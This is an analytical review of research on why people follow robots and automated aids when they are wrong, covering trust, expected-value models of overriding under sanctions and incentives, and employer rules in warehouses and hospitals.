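We can work out when following the robot would make sense. Suppose the robot is right with probability r and the person's own judgment is right with probability h, that their errors are independent, and that exactly one of them is right. When they disagree, the probability that the robot is the one that is right is

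r(1 − h) / [r(1 − h) + h(1 − r)].

If a robot is right about pill times 95% of the time and a person remembers them correctly 80% of the time, the robot is right in about 83% of their disagreements. If another robot is also right 95% of the time, but works with a cook who can tell a mushroom from a sausage 99% of the time, it is right in only about 16% of their disagreements. Someone who trusts both robots equally should therefore follow the first and reject the second when they disagree.

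Some viewers heard the robot explain that someone had changed the schedule on an iPad, using the family's shared account. This explanation changed whom they blamed. Among viewers who didn't hear it, 50% thought the person had made a mistake, such as misremembering the time, and about 5% thought somebody else had altered the robot's information. Among those who heard it, 22% thought the person had made a mistake and 35% thought somebody else had altered the information.

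The explanation changed decisions much less. Among those who chose one of the two times, 63% followed the robot with the explanation and 73% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. But people's choices did vary with whom they suspected. Of those who blamed the person, 87% chose the robot's time, compared with 46% of those who blamed the robot and 34% of those who thought somebody else had changed the robot's settings.

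The last two figures may be less alarming than they look. Taking a pill an hour early may have seemed harmless, and the questionnaire had no option for reading the label or ringing the pharmacy, apart from "Other". At home, checking would be the obvious thing to do, and a care robot that suggested checking whenever its user disagreed would be safer than one that only explained itself.

### The robot that encouraged risk

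A robot can push people to take a risk that isn't a mistake. In *The robot made me do it*, Hanoch, Arvizzigno and colleagues had 180 students each inflate 30 balloons on a computer screen. Each pump earned a penny, but students lost the money for a balloon if it burst before they cashed in. A third played alone, a third with a Pepper robot that gave the instructions and then kept quiet, and a third with a Pepper that urged them on. It asked things like "Why did you stop pumping?" when they stopped before 50 pumps or a balloon burst.

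The median student with the encouraging robot pumped 23% more than the median student playing alone, and burst 38% more balloons. The silent robot made little difference, so the effect came from the encouragement rather than the robot's presence.

But students with the encouraging robot also earned about 20% more on average than those playing alone. The rules of the game explain why. The chance of a burst was 1 in 128 on the first pump, 1 in 127 on the second, and so on, so a balloon survived k pumps with probability (128 − k)/128. Someone who always aimed for k pumps could therefore expect to earn

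k × (128 − k)/128 pence per balloon.

Expected earnings are about 23 pence for 30 pumps, 30 pence for 50, and a maximum of 32 pence for 64. The robot was therefore right to tell people who stopped before 50 that they were being too cautious.

Students playing alone also pumped less after a balloon burst, while those with the encouraging robot did not. Hanoch and colleagues interpret this as the robot's encouragement overriding people's direct experience. That could be dangerous with a real hazard, where an accident is a warning. In this game, though, each balloon's bursting point was random, so one burst was little guide to the next. An experiment in which the robot urged people on past 64 pumps would test whether they also follow encouragement that costs them money.

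### Inattention and misplaced belief

When someone follows a robot and uses a wrong ingredient, the remedy depends on why they did it. They may not have looked at the ingredient, or they may think the robot knows better, be reluctant to contradict it, be in a hurry, or want to help the researcher.

In *Overtrusting robots*, Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues distinguish complacency, a lack of vigilance, from overtrust, actively assuming that a system can do more than it can. The four cooks who missed the error were at least inattentive. A researcher could test for inattention by stopping the task just after the robot's mistake and asking what is on the chopping board. People who can't answer did not knowingly follow the mistake. Asking later is less reliable because the robot may have announced the error by then.

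The best remedy makes people look for themselves. Having cooks name the ingredient before it arrives might do this, and so might having a guide robot point out every exit before it recommends one. Warning people at the start of a shift that robots make mistakes probably helps less, because they have to remember the warning at the right moment.

People who have looked for themselves may still think that the robot has information they don't. A researcher can detect this by asking them, before their final decision, how likely the robot is to be right. If this belief is why they follow the robot, they should follow it less after seeing evidence that it performs badly.

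*Social influence under uncertainty in interaction with peers, robots and computers* (Zonca, Folsø and Sciutti, 2021) provides some evidence of such a belief. Drawing on their reciprocity experiments, the researchers compared how far people moved toward the estimates of the robot, the computer and a partner they believed to be human. People moved furthest toward the robot's estimates. The difference was largest at the start and shrank as people saw more of the answers, so they seem to have arrived with a high opinion of robots. The robot's estimates were good, so this doesn't show that such an opinion leads people into errors.

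The natural remedy for mistaken belief is to tell people how reliable the robot is. Karli and colleagues suggest periodically reminding people how long the robot usually runs between failures. But an overall figure could mislead. A cook told that the robot is right 95% of the time may conclude that the mushroom is probably fine. It would be more useful to tell the cook that the robot often confuses green vegetables, because the cook would then know when to check.

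### Deference, hurry and helpful participants

The five cooks who spoke up are harder to explain by inattention or belief. Karli and colleagues think the motivation to obey authority overpowered the cooks' independent thinking. That is plausible, but a cook who asks "What if it is wrong?" may still think the robot is probably right. The clearest sign of deference would be a person who privately gives the correct answer, is confident in it, and follows the robot anyway. Changing whether people see the robot's authority as legitimate, while keeping its accuracy the same, would provide further evidence.

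Wagner describes a field study in which a robot waited outside a locked student dormitory and asked passers-by to let it in. Fifteen people identified it as a possible bomb threat, and thirteen of them let it in anyway. They can't have trusted it much. Perhaps they thought a bomb was possible but very unlikely, or found it awkward to refuse a robot asking for help.

People who follow a robot despite their doubts need an easy way to act on them. The mock-kitchen robot could say "Tell me if this is the wrong one" each time it puts something down, so that objecting becomes part of the person's job. Permission to refuse would presumably work better if it came from whoever is in charge of the robot.

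The cooks had no deadline, so time pressure can't explain what happened in the kitchen. It may have mattered in the corridor, where the Georgia Tech researchers suggest that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. Wagner adds that stress may narrow people's attention to the most obvious route, which was the one the robot was pointing to. Researchers could test the effect of time pressure by giving some people an extra minute to decide and seeing whether fewer follow the robot. People in the virtual mazes weren't exposed to real smoke, but their behavior suggests that a deadline isn't enough on its own. Given 30 seconds to escape, they often gave up on a robot that had failed them.

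If people follow a wrong robot because they are in a hurry, they need to do their thinking beforehand. A fire drill that includes a robot pointing the wrong way might teach them to look for the exit sign. Explanations during the emergency could make matters worse if the robot is wrong, although they could help if the crowd is going the wrong way. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) found that people in a simulated evacuation were more likely to follow a robot against the movement of the crowd when it explained itself.

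Finally, participants may follow a robot because they want to help the person running the study. One of Salem's participants knew it was an experiment and "thought it best to do as I was told". Others saw the robot as an extension of the researcher, so they were obeying a person whose instructions came through the robot. Testing people who don't know they are in a study, like the students at the dormitory door, rules this out. About 80% of the individuals there let in a robot disguised as a food-delivery robot, so compliance with robots isn't limited to laboratories.

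This is mainly a problem for researchers, and changing the robot would not fix it. Employees may similarly follow a robot to satisfy the manager who bought it, especially if the manager can penalise them for refusing.

### When a robot admits its mistake

A robot that admits its error could help with several of these causes at once. In the kitchen, "I think I made a mistake" alerted cooks who hadn't noticed the error and resolved the doubts of those who were hesitating. Nobody used a wrong ingredient after hearing it. The only cook who used one in the second dish hadn't noticed the error and did so before the robot spoke.

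However, the dish without an admission always came first. By the second dish, people had already seen the robot bring the wrong thing and then replace it, so they may have learned to check. Karli and colleagues' data can't separate the effect of the admission from that of experience. Half the cooks should have had the round with the admission first, or a third group should have had two rounds without one. Error admission is a promising remedy, but the evidence for it will remain weak until someone runs such a comparison.

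A cook who puts down the mushroom because the supervisor robot says so is also deferring to the robot. This is fine as long as the robot recognises its mistakes. In the experiment it always did, because the researchers had programmed the mistakes in advance. A real robot that handed over a mushroom as sausage would presumably not have recognised the mistake.

Karli and colleagues suggest that robots could detect their errors from people's reactions. Cooks spoke, frowned, smiled or otherwise reacted to the error in 47 of 65 trials. A robot that detected a frown could stop and check what it had delivered. This might have helped the five who hesitated aloud, but it wouldn't have helped the four who noticed nothing, because they didn't react.

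The wording of an admission also affects trust. From the first dish to the second, average trust in the robot rose by 9 points out of 100 among people who heard it promise to do better, and by 4 points among those who heard the explanation. But only the explanation helps cooks predict when the robot will fail, because they learn from it to be careful with foods of the same colour. A designer who wants people to catch the next mistake should probably choose the explanation, even though people like the promise more. One participant doubted that the promise would work more than the "first few times".

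### Sufficient trust

Much research on robot errors is about how to regain trust. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* instead proposes "trust satisficing", or aiming for enough trust to do the task at hand. The amount needed depends on the situation. A team may need little trust to let a slow rover map an empty building, but a lot to let a drone fly near civilians.

When people trust a robot too little for the task, the robot can try to earn more trust, or a person can take over some of the control so that the task requires less trust. When they trust it too much, the robot or a teammate can warn them that a job may be beyond the robot's abilities, which the proposal calls trust dampening. The proposal also recommends agreeing before a mission on when control should pass from the robot to a person. This would suit emergencies, where people have little time to think.

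Sufficient trust is a better goal than maximum trust, but it doesn't by itself protect people from a wrong robot. "Enough to do the task" sets a minimum, while avoiding over-reliance requires a maximum. A safe arrangement needs both:

trust the task needs ≤ trust people have ≤ trust the robot deserves.

If a task requires people to trust a robot more than it deserves, warnings or reassurance cannot solve the problem. The task has to change, usually by giving a person more control.

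Tracking trust through people's behaviour, as the proposal suggests, could work against this, because the robot might treat more frequent overrides as a sign of falling trust that it should repair. A cook who throws out the mushroom has made a corrective override, and a robot that responds by trying to win back the cook's trust is treating good judgment as a problem to fix.

The proposal is a framework and includes no test of whether it makes people less likely to follow a wrong robot. The mock kitchen would be a good place to run one. A robot that can't reliably tell zucchini from spinach could put both on the table and ask the cook to pick. The cook would have to look at them, with no instruction to defer to.

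## How payoffs and penalties change reliance on automation

The cooks who doubted the mushroom would have lost nothing by leaving it out, but employees often lose something by refusing a machine's advice. Refusing takes time, may annoy a manager, and may lose money if the machine was right. These consequences can make it sensible to follow an aid that is probably wrong. People in experiments respond to them, though less neatly than simple arithmetic predicts. Nearly all of the experiments used advice on a screen or simulated equipment, not physical robots.

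### When overriding pays

Suppose a worker has to pass or reject a part, and an automated aid recommends the option the worker thinks is wrong. Exactly one of them is right, and the probability that the worker is right is q. The worker gains B for a correct result and loses C for a wrong one. The employer adds a sanction S if the worker overrides the aid and is wrong. Any override, right or wrong, also reduces the worker's payoff by D, which might be the time spent filling in a form or a fine for disobeying.

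| | Worker was right (probability q) | Worker was wrong (probability 1 − q) |
|---|---|---|
| **Worker overrides** | B − D | −C − S − D |
| **Worker follows the aid** | −C | B |

On average, overriding is worth qB − (1 − q)(C + S) − D, and following is worth (1 − q)B − qC. Overriding therefore pays when

(2q − 1)(B + C) > (1 − q)S + D.

The left side is what the worker expects to gain from better results, and the right side is the expected extra cost of overriding. If S and D are zero, the worker should override whenever q is above 0.50. Otherwise the threshold is

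q = (B + C + S + D)/(2(B + C) + S).

With B = C = 1, S = 1 and D = 0.6, the threshold is 3.6/5, or 0.72. A worker who is 70% likely to be right therefore defers, because overriding is worth −0.5 on average and following is worth −0.4. If B and C also reflect what the part is worth to the employer, deferring leaves the worker better off by 0.1 but lowers the expected result of the inspection by 0.8, from 0.4 to −0.4.

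In this example, S alone would raise the threshold to 0.60 and D alone to 0.65. S can't deter workers who are certain they are right, because they don't expect to incur it. But they incur D even when they are right, so if D is larger than B + C, they do better to follow an aid they know is wrong.

The cook in the earlier example, who can tell a mushroom from a sausage, is right in 84% of disagreements with the robot, so a sanction would have to be large to deter that cook. With D still at 0.6, S would have to be nearly five times the value of a correct dish.

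Now suppose the employer imposes the same sanction S on a worker who follows the aid when it is wrong. Overriding then pays when

(2q − 1)(B + C + S) > D.

With D = 0, the threshold returns to 0.50, however large S is. With D = 0.6 and S = 1, it is 0.60, which is lower than it would be with no sanction, because the form matters less when more depends on the result. Even if the rules set equal sanctions, supervisors may apply them unequally by investigating failed overrides but excusing anyone who did what the computer recommended.

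This model is illustrative, and nobody has measured these quantities in a real job. It assumes that workers know q and care only about their average payoff. Real people misjudge their confidence, and many are averse to losses. They also often have other options, such as asking a colleague.

The model also leaves out the effort of forming an opinion, since it begins with a worker who already disagrees with the aid. A worker who never looks at the part has nothing to disagree about. Suppose the aid is wrong in a share e of cases, and a check costs k and always reveals the mistake. Checking then pays when

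e(B + C − D) > k.

If the aid is wrong 6% of the time, checking a recommendation is worth 0.12 when overriding is free and 0.084 when the burden of overriding, D, is 0.6. A burdensome override procedure therefore discourages people from checking recommendations as well as from overriding them. Adding a sanction of 1 for following a wrong recommendation would raise the value of a check from 0.084 to 0.144.

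### Failing to look

People often fail to check an automated aid even when checking takes almost no effort. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes 80 students who flew a simplified flight simulator, keeping a target centred with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. It failed to announce 6 of 100 events, and six other times its recommendation contradicted the gauges or the map. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the other instruments were always right. They faced no sanction for mistakes.

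Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. They also missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without the aid. Students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was really 94%, so too much faith in it doesn't explain these errors. Overall, students with the aid still did better, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

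Skitka then gave people written scenarios in which a computer and a set of gauges disagreed, and told them how reliable each was. When people could see both sources, they showed no general preference for the computer. The students in the simulator therefore probably made errors because they didn't look at the gauges, rather than because they looked and dismissed them. If so, a penalty for errors could help by giving people a reason to look.

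### Having to justify a decision

Accountability, the obligation to explain and justify a decision to somebody, is a milder form of pressure. According to Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that holding people accountable for accuracy reduced over-reliance and made them less likely to accept a recommendation that other evidence contradicted.

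A small experiment on simulated combat identification supports the same conclusion. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students searched for targets with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, unless they were held accountable. Each combination of aid and accountability had only about 13 students, so this result needs replication.

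Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly simulated flights in computerised cockpits, and found that making them accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable made fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel that way. Pilots are also already accountable for their flying at work, so an experimenter can add little.

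Reminding people of their responsibility is weaker still. *Check the box!*, a study of hiring with AI recommendations, distinguishes accountability from responsibility, the duty to complete a task, which people can take on without anyone asking them to explain themselves. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* reports that emphasising users' responsibility for the final decision did not help. Two measures that give users something to check did help: telling them about the system's error rates and biases, and showing separate ratings of each candidate instead of one overall score.

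Accountability can also backfire, depending on whom people have to satisfy. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla point out in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that people may make worse decisions when they try to anticipate what a third party prefers. If a manager trusts the company's new robot, an employee may expect the manager to forgive a mistake made by following the robot but not one made by ignoring it. In the model, this expectation is a sanction S on wrong overrides alone, even if the company has no written penalty for them.

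### Ignoring a good aid

Pressure to follow an aid isn't always harmful, because people also ignore aids that are better than they are. In Bartlett and McCarley's *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (2017), 113 people across three experiments judged whether images of random dots were mostly blue or mostly orange. The dominant colour covered only about 52% of each image. A computer aid, which participants knew was right 93% of the time, gave its judgment first.

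Signal detection theory measures how well someone can tell two things apart with the statistic

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. Here a hit is calling an orange image orange, and a false alarm is calling a blue one orange. Guessing gives a d′ of 0. In the first experiment, participants working alone had a hit rate of 82% and a false-alarm rate of 14%, which gives a d′ of about 2. The aid's was 3. If the two make their errors independently, the best way of combining their evidence gives √(2² + 3²), or about 3.6. Participants with the aid reached only about 2.5.

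Participants were correct about 84% of the time alone and 90% with the aid. They would have scored 93% by always agreeing with the aid, and could have scored about 96% by perfectly combining its evidence with their own.

Under the override model, participants overrode the aid too often. Someone who is right 84% of the time and disagrees with an aid that is right 93% of the time is correct in only about 28% of those disagreements. With no sanction on overriding, the threshold for overriding is a 50% chance of being right, so participants should have given way unless an image looked unusually clear.

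In the third experiment, participants gained five points for each correct answer and lost five for each wrong one. The aid improved their d′ by 0.58, not clearly more than the 0.48 in the first experiment. The points had no cash value, so this is a weak test of incentives. But money might well have little effect too, since people paid for accuracy still wouldn't know when their own eyes are less reliable than the computer. A penalty for wrong overrides would probably have raised these participants' scores, because they overrode the aid too readily.

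The aid in the first and third experiments also displayed the strength of its evidence, but participants made little use of this information. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports a similar result from a task managing uncrewed vehicles. Displaying the automation's confidence did not help people use its advice more accurately, but making the automation more transparent did. Like the separate ratings in the hiring study, transparency gives people a way to check the advice.

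### Paying people to think for themselves

If people follow an aid because thinking for themselves is tiring, an employer could pay them for the effort. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) worked out how large the payment should be and tested it on 180 people online.

Let P_AI and P_H be the probabilities that the AI and the person are right, γ the reward for a correct result, β the penalty for a wrong one and λ the cost of the effort. A person who wants the best average payoff accepts the AI's answer when

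P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β).

When the person and the AI disagree and there are only two options, this is the override model with no sanction and with λ in place of D. Suppose a correct answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one earns nothing, and the effort of working out the answer feels like losing 1 penny. The person should then accept the AI's answer unless their own chance of being right exceeds the AI's by more than about 17 percentage points. They over-rely on the AI even though they judge its accuracy correctly.

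Holstein and colleagues add a bonus θ for a correct answer that the person works out independently. A bonus of λ/P_H exactly cancels the effect of effort, where λ is the loss the person feels from the effort and P_H is their chance of being right. For someone who is right half the time and feels the effort as a 1-penny loss, the bonus would be 2 pence.

In the experiment, people had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. They saw each photograph with the AI's answer and confidence, then either accepted the answer or classified the photograph themselves. Each of the three pay schemes covered 60 people and paid each person at most £1.80.

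| | Baseline | Static bonus | Dynamic bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for a correct answer | 6p | 3p | 3p |
| Bonus for solving correctly | None | 3p on every photograph | 6p, only where the AI was less confident |
| Accepted the AI's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Photographs completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

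Both bonuses greatly reduced how often people accepted the AI's answer. But people could collect a bonus by choosing to solve the problem and then entering the answer the AI had just shown them, and some said they did this. One wrote that they would tend to solve the task for the bonus "even if the AI's recommendation was correct."

We can estimate how much people's final answers changed by counting both the AI answers they accepted and the answers they entered themselves that matched the AI's. The static bonus cut acceptances by 37 percentage points, but it cut the share of final answers that agreed with the AI by only about 7 to 9 points. The dynamic bonus cut acceptances by 31 points and agreement by about 14 to 16. The ranges depend on whether the matching answers are a share of all photographs or only of those people chose to solve. Not all of the matching answers were copies, since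 people who solve a photograph themselves will often reach the same answer as the AI.

Most of the fall in acceptances also came where the AI's advice was worth taking. On photographs where people usually do better than the AI, the static bonus lowered acceptance of the AI's answer from 22% in the baseline group to 15%. On photographs where the AI does better, it lowered acceptance from 73% to 30%. Accuracy on those photographs still rose slightly, from 81% to 84%, presumably because many people who chose to solve them gave the AI's answer anyway.

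Holstein and colleagues conclude that the dynamic bonus improved accuracy and the static bonus reduced it, but their evidence is weak. They report both differences from the baseline as highly significant, yet each is only about a tenth of a standard deviation, which chance could easily produce with 60 people in each group. The dynamic bonus looked more useful on photographs where people do better than the AI, raising accuracy from 50% to 57%, but even that is uncertain with groups of this size. The fall in acceptances is far too large to be due to chance.

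The dynamic bonus also slowed people down and made the task feel more demanding. Multiplying accuracy by the number of photographs gives about 15 correct answers per person, compared with 16 in the baseline group and 17 with the static bonus. A factory that cares about total output might therefore prefer the static bonus, even though people gamed it.

Requiring people to give their own answer before they see the AI's would make gaming harder, because they would have nothing to copy. It would also slow every decision, including the many where the AI is right, so it would suit jobs where a missed error does serious harm.

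### Stakes and saying "I don't know"

In the override model, a person must either follow the aid or contradict it, but often the best response is to admit to not knowing. Marcoccia and colleagues studied this third option in five online experiments with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. Some could also consult an AI system, which the researchers chose because it got these questions wrong almost every time.

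In the first two experiments, which had no money at stake, people without the AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions, compared with 6% and 3% for people who could consult it.

In the other three experiments, half the participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table shows how the results changed when money was at stake.

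| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers explained the stakes once | 17% → 21% | 1% → 2% | 28% → 33% | 10% → 17% |
| Reminder with every question | 32% → 41% | 2% → 8% | 28% → 27% | 11% → 16% |
| Reminder, and AI advice appeared automatically | 35% → 39% | 1% → 7% | 27% → 27% | 7% → 14% |

Stakes made people more accurate with the AI in all three experiments, but without it only in the first. (One sentence in the paper mistakenly reverses this for the last experiment, saying that incentives helped when the AI was unavailable.) Stakes affected declining less consistently. They made no significant difference in the top row, increased declining with and without the AI in the middle row, and clearly increased it only with the AI in the bottom row.

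The improvement in accuracy seems to come from people relying less on the AI. When people could choose whether to consult it, those with money at stake consulted it on about half a question fewer out of six, on average, in one experiment and three quarters of a question fewer in the next. In the last experiment they could not avoid the advice, so they must have rejected it more often. Some may have looked the answers up elsewhere, which the researchers did not record, but then stakes should also have helped people without the AI, and mostly did not.

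The remaining over-reliance cost people money. In the middle experiment, people with the AI and money at stake got 16% of the questions right, declined 8% and got 76% wrong. Under the payment rule, that is a loss of about 36 cents over six questions, compared with about 3 cents for people without the AI. Someone who declined every question would have done better than both groups.

Confidence ratings suggest that people answered rather than declined because they thought they were probably right. With equal gains and losses, answering gives an expected gain if a person is more than 50% likely to be right. In the one experiment with stakes that asked about confidence, people without the AI rated theirs at 38 out of 100 on average, and people with it rated theirs at 74. If we read these ratings as percentages, people with the AI expected to gain by answering most questions, so the penalty gave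 them little reason to decline.

Their confidence was understandable, because nobody had told them that the AI was bad at these questions and they saw no sign of it during the experiment. Some newer models that Marcoccia and colleagues tried often got all but the hardest question right. People used to reliable assistants may have been following a sensible habit in an experiment designed to make that habit fail. The results show that people can be badly misled by an AI that is almost always wrong, but they don't show how stakes would affect people using one that is usually right.

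Other on-screen experiments have produced conflicting results on whether paying for accuracy reduces over-reliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues found earlier that it did. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested a bonus for raters who worked with AI assistance, and the bonus did not appear to reduce over-reliance. It seemed to make unaided raters more accurate on difficult examples, which left the AI less room to help, but it did not significantly improve accuracy overall. Raters who saw only the search results and evidence the AI had found, without its judgment, showed no over-reliance even on examples where the model was wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues also cite experiments by Shaw and Nave (2026) in which people became less accurate and more confident after consulting an AI that had secretly been made to err, and incentives did not eliminate the effect.

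These results suggest that money reduces over-reliance somewhat when people have another way to reach the answer and some reason to doubt the machine. They give little support to the idea that a larger bonus can make up for the lack of either.

### A trial of larger penalties

Few of these experiments can isolate the effect of a penalty, because a bonus and a penalty can be parts of the same payment. A Clemson University trial, *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives* (Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky, 2026), is designed to do so. According to its registration, 400 people will count objects in pictures, with and without an AI that is right two thirds of the time. Every correct answer earns 25 cents, and a wrong answer costs 12.5, 25 or 37.5 cents, depending on the group. In late October 2026, the registry listed the trial as ongoing and had no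 results.

Following the AI's answer is profitable on average in all three groups, but the profit falls from 12.5 cents per task at the lowest penalty to about 4 cents at the highest. The researchers also ask people how much they would pay for access to the AI, and predict that those who face larger penalties will pay more. For someone who expects to get 18 of 30 tasks right alone and 20 with the AI, the two extra correct answers are worth 75 cents at the lowest penalty and $1.25 at the highest. Penalties for errors can therefore give people a good reason to rely more on a machine, if it is more accurate than they are.

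The trial separately records whether people look at the AI's recommendation and whether they click a button to enter it as their answer. This should help show whether penalties make people consult the AI less or examine its advice more critically, which Marcoccia and colleagues could only partly distinguish. But because the penalty applies to every wrong answer, whether or not it came from the AI, the trial won't show what happens when mistakes made by overriding the AI carry an extra penalty.

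### The missing robot experiment

None of the robot experiments described so far varied both the penalty for refusing and whether the robot was right. In Saunderson and Nejat's experiment, Pepper threatened deductions but was always right. The robots in the kitchen and corridor experiments made mistakes, but participants faced no penalty for ignoring those robots.

The mock kitchen could combine the two. The robot would sometimes bring the right ingredient and sometimes the wrong one, and researchers would randomly assign cooks to one of four rules: no sanction, a deduction for wrongly overriding the robot, the same deduction for any wrong ingredient, or a deduction for every override. If the model is roughly right, cooks who pay only for wrong overrides should use more mushrooms than cooks who pay for any wrong ingredient. Cooks' responses to the correct deliveries would help show whether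 a rule made them better at judging the robot's choices or just more likely to accept them.

The experiment would need about 93 people under each rule, or some 370 in total, cooking one at a time, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 50% in the share of cooks who follow a mistake. Karli and colleagues' analysis included 32 people.

Without such an experiment, we can't say how much a threatened penalty adds to people's existing tendency to follow a robot that is wrong. It might add a lot by giving the cooks who hesitated another reason to give in, or it might add little because many of them gave in without any threat. It could even reduce compliance if people resent the threat, as some of Pepper's participants may have.

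We can't settle this from the on-screen results, because a robot changes several parts of the calculation at once. A mushroom on a chopping board is easier to check than the colour of a cartoon turtle, which should make people more willing to override the robot. But refusing may feel more awkward when a robot is waiting, which would raise D, and a person who has to act before the robot's next move has less time to work out who is right.

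## Employers' sanctions and the right to override

A robot that never threatens anyone can still be hard for workers to refuse, because their employer sets the targets, paperwork and discipline around it. A warehouse operator can make refusal harder without changing its robots, by requiring workers to find a supervisor before overruling one. Jois and Wagner, by contrast, had to build an exoskeleton to punish people by locking their arms.

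### From a work rule to a mistake

Suppose a worker packs orders at a station where robots deliver bins of goods and a light shows which bin to take from. The light then points to a bin that looks wrong. The table shows how six kinds of rule could affect what the worker does next.

| Employer's rule | Worker's choice | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly target | Checking the order uses time that counts against the target | Packs doubtful items unchecked |
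| Pace set by the robot | The next bin arrives whether or not the worker is ready | Stops reading labels when bins come fastest |
| Written reason for each override | Agreeing takes one tap, disagreeing takes a form | Lets small mistakes through |
| Supervisor's approval | The worker has to persuade someone who hasn't seen the item | Gives way unless the mistake is obvious |
| Discipline for any override | Being right is no protection | Packs an item they know is wrong |
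| Blame for failed overrides only | Following the robot is the safer way to be wrong | Gives way when probably right |

The first two rules need not mention the robot's advice. For example, a worker who takes 12 seconds per item can process 300 an hour without a pause. If the target is 285 and 15 items an hour look doubtful, checking them all at 20 seconds each takes five minutes and reduces the total to 275. To meet the target, the worker can check only nine and has to let the other six go. A manager who raises the target to 295 reduces the number of possible checks to three, perhaps without realising it.

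Written reasons for overrides can help an employer find and fix faults, for example when forty workers report that the robot confuses two brands of shampoo. To make the form less of a deterrent to overriding, the employer could also ask for reasons on a random sample of accepted recommendations.

In the expected-value model of overriding, the form and the wait for approval reduce the value of every override, while blame for failures applies only to the wrong ones, which are attributed to the worker by name.

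### Warehouses where robots bring the shelves

In Amazon's robotic warehouses, wheeled robots carry shelves to workers, who take out the item shown on a screen. *How Amazon Hid Its Safety Crisis* (Evans, 2020), an investigation for the news organisation Reveal, reports that Amazon expected these workers to pick up to 400 items an hour, compared with about 100 for those who walked to the shelves. In company records from 150 warehouses, serious injuries were about 50% more common at the robotic sites. The sites may have differed in other ways, such as what they stocked, so the robots' pace may not explain the whole gap. Amazon rejected the claim that it had a safety crisis.

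*How Amazon automatically tracks and fires warehouse workers for 'productivity'* (Lecher, 2019, The Verge) describes a letter from Amazon's lawyer about discipline at a warehouse in Baltimore. According to the letter, a system tracked each worker's rate and generated warnings and dismissals without input from supervisors. The warehouse dismissed about 300 full-time workers for low productivity in roughly a year. Amazon replied that the system didn't fire people automatically and that supervisors could override it.

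In 2024, California's labor commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million after finding that two warehouses had not given workers the written notice of quotas that state law requires. Amazon appealed, saying that it had no fixed quotas and judged workers over a long period, relative to the performance of the rest of the site. A relative standard can still discourage checking, since a worker who stops to look at a doubtful item falls behind colleagues who don't.

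These documents show that workers were closely tracked and many were dismissed, and the regulator's finding is about notice of quotas. None of this shows how often workers went along with a robot's mistake. It is an inference, though a fairly safe one, that a fast pace leads to unchecked errors.

### Alerts and predictions on a screen

The best-documented case of pressure to agree with a machine's judgment involves software, not a robot. Bannon (2023), in the Wall Street Journal's *When AI Overrules the Nurses Caring for You*, describes Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California. An alert flagged one of her patients for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Beebe was sure the alert was wrong because the patient had leukaemia, which can raise the white blood cell count as sepsis can. Hospital rules required nurses to follow a protocol after such an alert unless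 a doctor approved an exception. Beebe said she also faced discipline if she overrode the alert and was wrong. She drew the patient's blood, as the protocol required, and the patient did not have sepsis.

She needed a supervisor's approval to override the algorithm and could be blamed if the override proved wrong. The threat of discipline is her own account, and as a union representative at the hospital she already had a view on the matter. A survey by the union National Nurses United suggests that she isn't alone. Of 1,042 nurses, 24% said an algorithm had prompted them to make choices they thought were against patients' interests. Of those, 17% said they could override it, 31% said they couldn't, and 34% said they needed permission from a doctor or supervisor. A union's survey may attract nurses with complaints, so these figures don't reliably show how common such rules are.

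A wrong alert matters more when it leads to treatment. The Associated Press's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* (Perrone, 2025) reports the account of Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Nevada. After a sepsis alert, the protocol called for a large dose of intravenous fluid, but Hart saw that the patient was on dialysis. Extra fluid is risky for such patients because their failing kidneys can't remove it. Hart says a supervising nurse told him to follow the protocol anyway, and that the patient got a slower infusion only because a doctor stepped in.

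At naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, software called nH Predict estimated how many days a patient would need in a rehabilitation facility. In STAT's *UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm to cut off Medicare patients' rehab care*, Ross and Herman (2023) report, from internal documents they obtained, that naviHealth told staff to keep stays within 3% of the software's prediction, and later within 1%. For a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. If managers applied the target to an average over many patients, a case manager who gave one patient three extra days would have to cut three days from other patients' stays.

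The documents establish the target, but patients' families also allege in a lawsuit that the company disciplined and fired staff who departed from the predictions, whatever the patient needed. They also allege that the software was wrong about 90% of the time, based on the share of denials reversed on appeal. But they say only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, and those who do probably have the strongest cases, so the error rate among all decisions could be far lower. UnitedHealth answered that the software was a guide and did not make coverage decisions. In February 2025, a federal judge let two contract-related claims go ahead and dismissed the others, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

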